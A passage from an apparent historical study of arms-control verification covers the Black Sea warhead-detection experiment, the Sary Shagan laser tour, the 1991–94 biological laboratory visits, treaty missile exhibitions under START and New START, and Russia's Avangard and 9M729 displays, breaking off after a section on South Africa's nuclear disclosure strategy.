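The most successful Soviet instrument was a neutron detector on a helicopter. Weapon plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons that can be detected at a distance. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and compared the neutron count in each with the background. From about 30 meters, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, well over the alarm level of 2.5. From about 76 meters it gave 2.9, barely over the alarm level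 of 2.7. The designers claimed a range of 100 to 150 meters, but a single marginal detection at 76 meters is weak evidence for that.

Belyaev and his colleagues disclosed that Soviet helicopters had already flown the system past NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and had detected nuclear weapons on some American vessels in the Mediterranean. The Soviet Union had therefore sometimes learned which ships carried nuclear weapons, even though the US Navy refused to say. By revealing the method, the Soviet Union also gave the Americans a reason to shield their warheads against it.

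### The limits of the trial

Fetter and von Hippel, in *The Black Sea Experiment*, acknowledge that the warhead was easy to detect because its launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above deck. A layer of tungsten inside the launcher's tube could have hidden it. Inspectors could find such a layer by eye or by shining gamma rays through the tube, but they could not find a warhead that the navy had left on shore. The missile was also a medium-range anti-ship weapon, while the dispute was over long-range missiles.

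The team never measured a conventional missile. A treaty that banned only nuclear cruise missiles would require inspectors to confirm that the missiles still on board were not nuclear, which is harder than finding a warhead after the host has pointed out its position. Sally Ride, the physicist and former astronaut, and two colleagues proposed that inspectors scan each missile on land with high-energy rays and mark it with a tamper-proof "fingerprint" to check later on the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed* reports that one of the three had toured American warships and found the missiles too large to move around below deck, so inspectors could do most of their work beside the launchers.

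### Cruise missiles after 1989

The experiment aboard the *Slava* did not get sea-launched cruise missiles into START. In September 1989, less than three months later, American and Soviet officials meeting in Wyoming agreed to set the issue aside and continue with the rest of the treaty. START, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, left the missiles to separate political declarations, without inspections. Washington had wanted essentially this arrangement before the experiment.

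Private talks with the chief Soviet negotiator had also led Cochran to believe that Moscow would store its surface ships' tactical nuclear weapons on land if the United States did the same. He put this to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who rejected it in December 1989. Powell wrote that storing the weapons ashore did not suit the navy's operating procedures, that reloading them in a crisis could alarm other countries, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify limits. The experiment addressed only the last objection, and it evidently did not convince Powell.

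On September 27, 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear cruise missiles, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made a similar pledge on October 5. The two countries carried out the withdrawals over roughly the next two years.

The pledges resembled Cochran's proposal, but there is little reason to think the experiment caused them. Cochran describes both in the same account but offers no evidence of a connection. The withdrawals were unilateral and were not jointly verified, so they did not use the methods the scientists had tested. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 is a more likely cause, because it raised fears about who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

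Cochran considers the experiment's political effect more important than its physics because, he says, policymakers pay more attention to a demonstration in front of the press than to a scholarly report. He may be right about their attention, but in this case it did not change American policy on naval weapons. The scientific benefit was more certain. According to Cochran, the experiment had produced the only unclassified gamma-ray spectrum of a nuclear warhead as of 2011, and researchers could use it to design later inspections.

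### The lasers at Sary Shagan

On July 8, three days after the experiment, Velikhov took an American group to the laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Central Committee had refused to open in 1987. On the way they visited a plutonium factory in the Urals. In 1985 the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* had claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and had included a drawing of Sary Shagan with a white beam shooting into the sky. Such claims helped to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop missile defenses. Von Hippel guessed that the site had probably earned the program an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*.

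This display was meant to show that a capability was absent, and the visitors could check much of it. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) lists 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, though only 1 or 2 kilowatts of its output reached the device that aimed the beam. The computer used punch cards. The staff said they tracked aircraft fitted with reflectors up to 70 kilometers away but had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

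The NRDC group estimated that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. The Soviet hosts could have replaced a strong laser with a weak one before the visit, but the rest of the site would have been harder to disguise. The mirrors had no cooling, which a powerful beam would probably have required. The carbon dioxide laser used about 400 kilowatts of electricity, so an equally efficient laser 1,000 times as powerful would need 400 megawatts, while the whole complex had a supply of 5 megawatts.

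The power supply was not conclusive evidence, however. The visitors also saw an unfinished underground room nearby, about 70 meters long. Their hosts said that engineers had planned around 1970 to install a high-powered laser there, powered by chemical explosions, but had abandoned the project early. The empty room supported the claim that the weapon did not exist, but it also confirmed that the Soviet military had wanted one.

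After studying the group's videotape, the Pentagon said it still believed the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. Frank Gaffney, by then outside the government, said the group had been duped by a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The Pentagon did not explain how such weak lasers could do the damage. It was also asking Congress for $94.5 million for its own anti-satellite weapons, while the NRDC was campaigning for arms control. Gaffney was right that the visit covered only one site, and the Soviet hosts refused to discuss their laser research elsewhere or open it to inspection.

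Von Hippel thought visits could still work for inspection. In an editor's comment in *Threshold Limits on ABM and ASAT Systems* (1990), he compared the costs of three ways to check for anti-satellite lasers: billions of dollars for satellites that watched for test beams, millions for monitoring stations around suspect sites, and about $10,000 for inspectors' air tickets. Inspectors would know where to go because a laser weapon needs a large power supply, equipment to remove heat and a building that opens to the sky, all of which satellites can photograph. This would make lasers easier to inspect for than small batches of nerve agent, provided the host opened every site the inspectors asked to see.

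In December 1989, Soviet officials toured a high-energy laser that the company TRW was developing in California for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility* reported that the hosts wanted to show that reciprocal inspections of research sites could be part of a treaty on space-based defenses. The two governments never concluded such a treaty.

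## The biological laboratory visits of 1991 to 1994

In January 1991, eighteen months after American visitors saw the lasers at Sary Shagan, the Soviet Union let British and American experts into four biological laboratories. The hosts again wanted to show that they had no weapons program, although this time they did have one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Members may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective work, so holding them breaches the convention only if such work doesn't justify the types and quantities held. According to a United Nations document, the members repeated this test in their instructions to a group of experts, who first met in 1992 to look for ways of checking compliance.

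A witness cannot see what a microbe is for, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. Scientists who want to protect soldiers from plague need live plague bacteria, and they may test their detectors in an aerosol chamber, a sealed room for spraying microbes as a fine mist. Weapon designers use similar chambers. The hosts at Shikhany could display shells, but a laboratory can destroy its cultures before guests arrive and grow them again from a small sample. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their dead zone for such reasons.

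### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. He described a huge secret biological weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Its first deputy director, Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), later defected too and told Congress that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and made up over half of the program (Alibek 1999). David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, disagrees in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002), placing Biopreparat at the edge of a program whose center was military. If he is right, the visitors never saw the most important sites, because the Defense Ministry refused to open any of its own.

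British prime minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev in June 1990. He replied that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction", according to Hoffman's slides for a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Internal documents in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders were meanwhile debating how to handle the cover-up.

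Gorbachev then invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat. Diplomats negotiated the length of the visits, the size of the team and its vaccinations, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Kelly says the visitors wanted these four sites because Pasechnik knew them well. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek says Biopreparat chose the sites it could open with the least risk. Both accounts may be partly right. Alibek expected the visitors to insist on Pasechnik's old institute, and his staff had already removed the evidence of weapons work there.

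### Four laboratories in January 1991

The team had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and two days at each site. The visits were confidential, and both governments were still keeping the team's reports secret in 2002.

Alibek, the host, set out to waste the visitors' time. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institute directors gave long speeches and stocked up on vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. Alibek admits this was a bluff. He had ordered the laboratories disinfected, and the visitors could have walked through them without protective clothing. According to Kelly, the hosts used the same excuse to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers.

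Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer, got into a six-sided steel chamber at Obolensk. The hosts claimed the light did not work. When a colleague handed him a torch, one of the Soviet staff grabbed it and would not let go, he recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*. He eventually saw that the inner steel door was heavily dented, as it would be if someone had set off small explosive charges inside to spread microbes. The hosts said workmen had used hammers to make the door fit.

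Alibek tells nearly the same story, though he heard about the struggle secondhand and puts the dents on the walls. The agreement is good evidence because the episode was so embarrassing to one side. But the accounts are not fully independent, because Alibek met some of the visitors again at a reunion in Virginia in 1998. His dates are also unreliable. He places the farewell banquet in Leningrad on the day after the Gulf War bombing began, but by his own calendar the team had barely finished at the second of the four sites by then.

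The team next visited Vector, a virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia. The World Health Organization had restricted the smallpox virus to one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Moscow, so any smallpox work at Vector would have broken that arrangement. Frank Malinoski, an American army researcher, said in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that the hosts said they were working with smallpox. Davis remembered a flat denial, after which the staff kept his group waiting for about an hour while they made telephone calls. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted the work and senior officials then contradicted them, which reconciles the two accounts.

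The visitors to Vector also asked to take air samples and smears. Alibek said he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country and offered to ask for permission, which might take a while. They dropped the request. He had feared for months that they would bring equipment able to detect viral DNA, which would have given "irrefutable evidence of smallpox". This team had to rely mostly on what it saw and what the staff said, whereas the Americans and Soviets who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 had brought their own instruments.

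In Leningrad, one visitor noticed a large milling machine that had been too heavy to move. The deputy director said it was for milling salt, but such a machine can grind dried microbes into a powder fine enough to inhale.

### How much the visitors learned

Most of these details had a possible innocent explanation, and Alibek had prepared one for the dents. The staff were supposed to say that they used explosives only to learn how to protect soldiers from germ weapons. This would have been much harder to refute, but the scientist on duty forgot it and said that hammers had made the dents.

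The size of the program was harder to explain away. Malinoski saw fermenters a story and a half high, and a building at Obolensk with three floors for plague research. By comparison, the US Army did its defensive work in two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Malinoski also found rooms the staff had emptied, including a cold store about 40 feet square and two stories high. Nobody would say what the cold store had contained.

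Malinoski considered the earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's testimony the main proof. The visit made the testimony more credible, but a team that hadn't heard it would have known much less about where to look and might have accepted some of the hosts' explanations. Kelly also thought the visits had confirmed the intelligence without producing a "smoking gun".

Both sides were pleased with the result. Malinoski says the team came home proud of what it had found. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the foreigners had become suspicious but could prove nothing.

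On March 15, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union had a colossal biological warfare program. "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Gorbachev replied, according to Hoffman's slides at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to the slides, Gorbachev did not know the full details, and the military had promised to shut the program down but did not. Alibek, who worked inside the program, recalls that in 1990 he was closing production lines under a decree from Gorbachev while a colleague was ordering new railcars for mobile germ factories.

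The visitors' suspicions were therefore justified, and their governments shared them, but no new limit followed that spring. Malinoski thinks Washington should have demanded that the Soviet Union close the institutes. But Washington was preoccupied with the Gulf War, and the Soviet government insisted on inspecting American laboratories first.

### The Soviet visit to America

Thirteen Soviet visitors arrived in Washington on December 11, 1991, two weeks before Gorbachev resigned. About half were military officers, and Alibek was the senior member from Biopreparat. The Pentagon imposed a news blackout. The Soviet side had picked the four sites to visit. Three were military sites where the United States had worked on germ weapons before President Nixon ended the program in 1969, and the fourth belonged to a contractor that made vaccines.

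The visitors had no special testing equipment, but their hosts at Fort Detrick gave them a map and let them choose buildings. Soviet intelligence officers had pointed out a circular building in satellite photographs as a possible test chamber. The building contained a pile of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted some and confirmed it was salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles.

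At Pine Bluff, a former weapons factory in Arkansas, Alibek saw dust on the floor, cracked insulation and an abandoned notebook from 1973. The old filling plant for bomblets had become a medical laboratory. He concluded that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons, although one of the officers was still looking for them and climbed a water tower.

Kelly reports that the Soviet side cited the same bunkers, fermenters and derelict filling lines as evidence that the United States had kept its weapons program in reserve and could restart it. Davis, who had helped plan the American openness, said the idea that a restart would take only months was nonsense.

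People can reach opposite conclusions from the same tour if they disagree about how well the host could have hidden a program. Two visitors might both start out 70 percent sure that a secret program exists, and both expect to find nothing if it doesn't. The first thinks a real program would have left traces, so that the sites would have only a 0.2 chance of looking clean. After a tour that finds nothing, that visitor's belief falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30), or about 32 percent. The second puts the chance at 0.9, because the Americans could have cleaned up or moved the work elsewhere, and that visitor's belief falls only to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.30), or about 68 percent.

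The visitors from Biopreparat had good reason to choose the higher figure, since they had just cleaned up four laboratories for foreigners. At the Dugway test site in Utah, Alibek was impressed by how readily the Americans answered, but he remembered that his own technicians had rehearsed theirs.

Some Soviet officials may not have cared what the visitors saw. According to Alibek, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told one member of the delegation before the trip to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. Kalinin had reason to defend the program. In 1989 he had told a Politburo commission that nuclear weapons cost 800 times as much as biological weapons. The delegation wrote a ten-page report, and Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved an American program existed. The military recommended that Russia continue its own offensive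 research. Alibek says that this made him resign.

His account favors him, since he had worked on such weapons for nearly twenty years and later made a career in the United States. But Davis also believed that part of the delegation had accepted the evidence and that hardliners prevailed in Moscow. The American display truthfully showed that there was no weapons program, but it did not change Soviet policy. Greater openness at the four sites could not have satisfied officials who thought the weapons were elsewhere, or those who needed an American program to justify their own.

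### The Trilateral Statement

President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had broken the convention. On April 11 he banned offensive biological research. Kelly credits the visits with encouraging the admission, though Yeltsin also had a political interest in exposing what the previous government had done.

Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on September 14, 1992. Russia declared that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. It also said that it had cut the staff of military biological programs by half and their research funding by 30 percent. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) gives the terms for future visits:

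- British and American teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, with "unrestricted access", samples, interviews and recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets.
- After the first visits to Russia, Russian teams could make comparable visits to American and British sites.
- Working groups would discuss reciprocal visits to military sites, but the statement did not grant access to them.

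The terms for civilian sites corrected many of the faults of the January 1991 visits, but the most suspicious Russian sites were military and remained closed.

The first step was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. Kelly recalls that the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left frustrated.

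Negotiators then took until May 1993 to agree on how to protect commercial secrets. They adopted "managed access", which lets a host restrict what inspectors see as long as it cooperates enough to answer their concerns. Teams visited plants at Pokrov and Berdsk that October, then Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, they found signs of weapons work after 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

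Official accounts differ on the number of sites. One British minister counted five (Hansard, 1994) and another counted four (Hansard, 1999). The 1994 count probably includes the November inquiry.

The visitors got less access than the statement provided for. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organizations, but the Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site. To inspect a neighboring organization, the visitors had to use one of their four allowed visits.

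### Pfizer's objections

In February and March 1994, Russian teams visited an American government laboratory for animal diseases, Evans Medical in Liverpool, and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer's site at Vigo, Indiana, had been an anthrax weapons plant in the Second World War. Its equipment was clearly from the 1940s, but nobody had paid to demolish it.

The visit to Evans Medical went smoothly. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors access, and British officials were satisfied that it had shown it was complying with the convention.

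Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's business, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. He names the industry's reaction as one reason why, in 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention. The burden of disclosure, which in earlier cases had fallen on governments and their armed forces, now fell on a company with no weapons to give up and nothing to gain from an agreement.

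### Why the visits stopped

When the three sides met in London in April 1994, Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their former weapons programs, but Russia did not. Russia gave a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but it fell well short of what the others expected. Russian negotiators also wanted rules limiting each military visit to two days and to a narrowly defined part of a site.

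The exchange ended partly because of disagreement over reciprocity, which had also helped to start it. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate Russia, which had admitted cheating, while Russia wanted each side to make the same number of visits. Russia had far more suspicious sites, so equal numbers would have left most of them unseen. Western leaders also had other business with Yeltsin and, according to Davis, did not want to destabilize him. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process but received no reply.

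Obolensk destroyed some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk switched to other work. But Kelly was unsure how much of this was due to the visits, since Russian institutes were short of money and had commercial reasons to convert.

The United States later gained more access through funding than it had through the Trilateral Statement. It began to pay former weapons scientists for joint research and to improve safety at their laboratories. This gave American officials routine access to former weapons laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Kelly found that such exchanges built some confidence but rarely revealed much about past programs. In 2002, ten years after the statement, the Russian military's biological sites were still closed to British and American inspectors.

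## Weapons exhibitions required by treaty, and one that failed in 2019

The laboratory visits of the 1990s broke down partly over the terms of access. Negotiators on long-range nuclear weapons agreed on such terms in advance. START and its successor New START, signed in 2010, required the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to show each other their missiles and bombers at events the treaties call exhibitions.

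A treaty that limits missiles and bombers works only if inspectors can recognize each type. The exhibitions had the modest purpose of giving inspectors a measured example of each type to compare with what they later found at the bases.

### The first exhibitions

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an official American commentary, describes three kinds of exhibition that START provided for. In the first, the host showed each type of long-range missile so that inspectors could confirm its dimensions. In the second, the host showed bombers and their cruise missiles and pointed out the features that distinguished one category from another. This kind left out bombers of types never tested with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, so the United States did not have to show its B-2 stealth bomber. The third kind let inspectors check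 that bombers declared as non-nuclear met the treaty's standards for conversion.

For most Soviet land-based missiles, the host had to show a complete missile outside its launch canister, a separate first stage and the canister, which could be empty. The rules are in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs*. Inspectors took the measurements, but their escorts chose the points on the missile to measure. This gave the host limited opportunity to mislead them, because later inspectors measured at the same points, and a host could not easily disguise the length of a missile lying in the open.

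A separate agreement brought the exhibitions forward to within 240 days of the treaty's signature. It limited each team to 15 inspectors and kept what they learned confidential, according to the U.S. State Department text. In the first exhibition, on September 17, 1991, a Soviet team examined B-1 and B-52 bombers in Texas. Fifteen Soviet inspectors recorded data on Minuteman and Peacekeeper missiles at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on November 4 and 5. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *1990s* explains that Moscow used the data to check the descriptions it had received during the negotiations. Each government could therefore verify the other's figures before ratifying the treaty.

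These exhibitions did not bring about START's limits, which the two presidents had already signed. They made the limits easier to enforce.

### An exhibition under New START

New START's rules for exhibitions are in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* and in *New START ABA*, an official article-by-article analysis. An exhibition went roughly as follows.

1. A country that introduced a new type, variant or version of a long-range missile, launcher or nuclear bomber notified the other. It did the same when it first converted a launcher or bomber of a given type to another use.
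2. If the other country chose to attend, it sent up to ten inspectors, who arrived one or two days early.
3. The host explained the purpose of the exhibition, listed the items, and supplied technical data and a photograph of each distinguishing feature.
4. The host showed the items. For a missile kept in a canister, these were again a complete missile, a separate first stage and the canister. The inspectors looked from places the host chose and compared the features with the photographs.
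5. The inspectors measured each item at points the host chose and compared the results with the declared data.
6. If the inspectors asked, the host took three photographs of each item and gave them copies. They could not use cameras of their own.
7. The two sides recorded the features, data and measurements in a report.

Inspectors could not publish what they had learned unless both governments agreed, even after they left the job. This secrecy did less harm to an exhibition's purpose than it would have at Shikhany, because the inspectors reported to the officials who would use the measurements.

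### How inspectors used the measurements

New START let each country carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could look inside a covered object or container only if it was big enough to hold a missile, meaning each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of an agreed reference size. At Russian bases for land-based missiles, the reference size was 19.5 meters long and 1.95 meters in diameter, so the thresholds were about 18.9 and 1.89 meters, and inspectors could not look inside a crate 17 meters long. If Russia deployed a smaller missile, the two sides would have to revise the reference size, and to do that they would need reliable dimensions for the new missile.

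The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes so they could no longer fire ballistic missiles. Inspectors could check a tube for every distinguishing feature recorded at the first exhibition, to make sure nobody had reversed the conversion.

The exhibition rules did not require the host to show a bare warhead. Later inspections did involve warheads, because New START counted the number actually on each missile. START's older counting rules gave a much higher total. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States reported over 5,900 deployed warheads under those rules in July 2009, when the Pentagon said it had fewer than 2,200.

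During these inspections the host could cover each warhead separately, provided the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front of the missile from no more than five meters away. If the host claimed that an object there was not nuclear, it had to prove this and could choose to use a radiation detector. The scientists aboard the *Slava* had not tried this test in 1989.

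The procedure eased the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspectors learned how many warheads a missile carried, but very little about their design.

### New weapons in Europe

European states have a similar arrangement for conventional weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures agreed by the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia. According to a 2010 OSCE decision, the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the document covers must demonstrate it to the others. Since the 2011 edition, states may hold the demonstration before they formally deploy the weapon, which the OSCE notes lets them save money by combining it with other events.

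Demonstrations under the Vienna Document make it less likely that a neighbor will be alarmed by a weapon it has never seen. They do not verify a limit on how many weapons a state may have, because the document does not set one.

### Avangard

In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors the Avangard, a glider that a rocket releases at high speed. President Vladimir Putin had unveiled it the year before and claimed its sharp maneuvers would make missile defenses useless. The Russian military said it could fly at 27 times the speed of sound, according to Air Force Times' *Russia shows hypersonic weapon to US inspectors* (2019).

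The Russian Defense Ministry announced that it had shown its Avangard hypersonic missile system to the United States during a visit from November 24 to 26, 2019. It said it had done so under New START to keep the treaty "viable and effective" (TASS, *Russia demonstrates Avangard hypersonic missile system to US*, 2019).

The most useful result was that Russia, by presenting the Avangard to treaty inspectors, in effect accepted that New START covered it. Russia might have argued otherwise, because the treaty limited ballistic missiles, which follow an unpowered arc for most of their flight, and the Avangard is a maneuvering glider. The treaty allowed each country 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each silo with an Avangard would therefore count toward Russia's 800.

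The inspectors probably learned little about the rocket itself. The Avangard fits on an SS-19 booster, according to *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States* (Dahlgren, 2019). START had required Moscow to exhibit the SS-19, a Soviet missile, within a year of signing.

The inspectors could not learn from the display how fast the glider flew or whether it could evade missile defenses, because neither can be measured on a stationary weapon. They did not need to know, because New START did not limit speed or maneuverability. Russia did not delay the weapon. It had reportedly put the first two in silos earlier that month, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia’s Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile* (2019), and planned to put them on duty in December.

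The two governments extended New START for five years on February 3, 2021, two days before it was due to expire. The Avangard visit had removed one possible objection to an extension, but President Biden had taken office two weeks earlier, and the change of president probably mattered much more.

### The missile in the canister

Ten months before the Avangard visit, Russia showed another missile, the 9M729, but convinced few of the people it needed to convince. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States said that the 9M729, a cruise missile, violated this ban. Russia replied that its maximum range was 480 kilometers. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to inspect the missile.

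Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, had said in November 2018 that Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher only for missiles not meant for use on land. If Coats was right, Russia had used this exception to develop a banned weapon.

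On January 23, 2019, the Russian Defense Ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to Patriot Park, a military theme park near Moscow. Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry to present Iskander-M 9M729 missile at briefing* quotes the ministry as calling this a transparency measure. The display was meant to prove that the 9M729 lacked the range the Americans feared.

Just over 20 foreign military officials attended, none from a NATO country, according to the ministry's figures in an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. American officials stayed away, a source told TASS (*Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*). The people the argument was mainly meant for were therefore absent, though journalists were there to report it.

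The Russian defence ministry said it was showing the 9M729 missile for the first time. But its list of exhibits, reproduced in Polygon Journal's *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile*, consists of a launcher and two canisters, one for the 9M729 and one for an older missile, the 9M728. The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* confirms that the missiles were not on view. START had required parties to exhibit both the canister and the missile outside it.

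Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, presented the 9M729 as an improved 9M728. According to The Drive, it had a more powerful warhead and better guidance, which made it longer and heavier and slightly reduced its range. The new launcher carried four missiles instead of two. Russia also insisted that nobody could readily modify the missile to fly further.

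This account was possible, but the visitors could not check it. A cruise missile flies like a small jet aircraft, and its range in steady flight is approximately

*R* = (*v* / *c*)(*L* / *D*) ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁).

Here *v* is the speed, *c* is the rate at which the engine burns fuel per unit of thrust, and *L* / *D* is the ratio of lift to drag. The missile weighs *m*₀ at launch and *m*₁ when the fuel is gone. A visitor might estimate the ratio of lift to drag from the missile's shape, but could not see how much fuel it carries or how efficient its engine is.

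Two hypothetical missiles look identical and each weigh 1,500 kilograms at launch. One carries 100 kilograms of fuel, while the other has a lighter warhead and carries 400. If the first can fly 480 kilometers, the second can fly 480 × ln(1500/1100) / ln(1500/1400), or about 2,160 kilometers. If the missiles were in canisters, observers could not see their shapes either.

The canister's size did not help Russia's case, because a missile of roughly that size could have a banned range. The canister was about 7.9 meters long and half a meter across. The War Zone compares it with the RK-55, a ground-launched cruise missile that the Soviet Union canceled because it would have broken the INF Treaty. The RK-55 was only 15 centimeters longer than the canister.

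Matveyevsky also said that military exercises in 2017 had confirmed the range of 480 kilometers, according to RFE/RL. But the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out. A flight of 480 kilometers shows that the missile can go at least that far, because the crew could have ended the flight early or launched with a partly filled tank.

The Kyiv Post fact-check *Russia demonstrates missile claiming no violation of INF only to prove opposite* (2019) overstates the case in its headline. The canister was closed, so the display could not prove whether the missile's range was long or short. The record of test flights was stronger evidence for the American charge, but Washington published its conclusions about the flights without the tracking data, so outsiders had to decide which government to trust.

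Russia could have let inspectors measure the 9M729's fuel tank and engine, which would have allowed a rough estimate of its range. Under the same treaty, Soviet hosts once took a missile out of its canister and separated its two stages, and American inspectors measured and weighed the stages with their own devices, according to the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*. The United States would still have needed to know that the 9M729 on show was the same as those in service, so inspectors would have had to choose it from a deployed unit.

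Nine days after the display, the United States announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, and it left on August 2, 2019. The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* (2019) described the display as Russia's latest attempt to prevent the withdrawal. Before the display, Washington had already threatened to withdraw, so even a better one might have come too late.

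### After New START

The inspections that made treaty exhibitions useful ended before New START expired. The two countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would still respect the numerical limits. New START allowed an extension of no more than five years, so it expired on February 5, 2026.

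The duty to show new weapons ended with New START. American and Russian analysts still have the measurements from earlier exhibitions, which help them recognize older missiles. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not a missile's identification number or how many warheads are under its nose cone. The United States is developing a new land-based missile, the Sentinel, which it would have had to exhibit to Russian inspectors under the treaty.

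## South Africa's planned disclosure and North Korea's displays at Yongbyon

South Africa planned to reveal its bomb if it needed foreign help in a war, and North Korea showed its nuclear facilities to improve its bargaining position in talks with the United States. Both countries wanted to gain something new from such displays, whereas the United States and Russia exhibited missiles to support limits they had already accepted.

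### South Africa's three phases

South Africa's apartheid government began developing nuclear explosives in the early 1970s, at first for mining and construction. By 1977 it wanted them as protection against Soviet-backed forces in the region, especially Cuban troops in Angola. In April 1978 the head of government approved a three-phase strategy, which Stumpf (1995), chief executive of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later described in a lecture.

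1. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb.
2. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government would consider telling certain powers, such as the United States, in confidence.
3. If those powers still did not intervene, it would consider announcing the bomb publicly or exploding one underground.

The prospect of a nuclear test in the third phase made the confidential disclosure in the second more persuasive. A confidential claim to have the bomb proves little, but a government that wanted to prevent a test might offer South Africa protection in exchange for calling it off. South Africa therefore needed a device it could explode quickly, and engineers built one in 1978. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, South Africa kept this device for demonstration and never turned it into a deliverable weapon. In 1987 officials returned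 to the test site in the Kalahari Desert, inspected the shafts and built an iron shed over one of them.

The strategy never went beyond the first phase, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. An earlier episode gives some reason for doubt. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence noticed preparations at the Kalahari site and alerted Washington. South African officials later said they had planned only a rehearsal without a nuclear explosion. Western governments pressed them not to test, the French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", and South Africa abandoned the site. South Africa wasn't asking for military help at the time, but the reaction suggests that threatening a test could just as easily have led Western governments to punish the country as to protect it.

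Most of what outsiders know about the strategy comes from people who worked on the program. Many members of the African National Congress, which opposed apartheid, did not believe their accounts and thought the government would have used the bombs against black Africans.

### Accounting for the uranium

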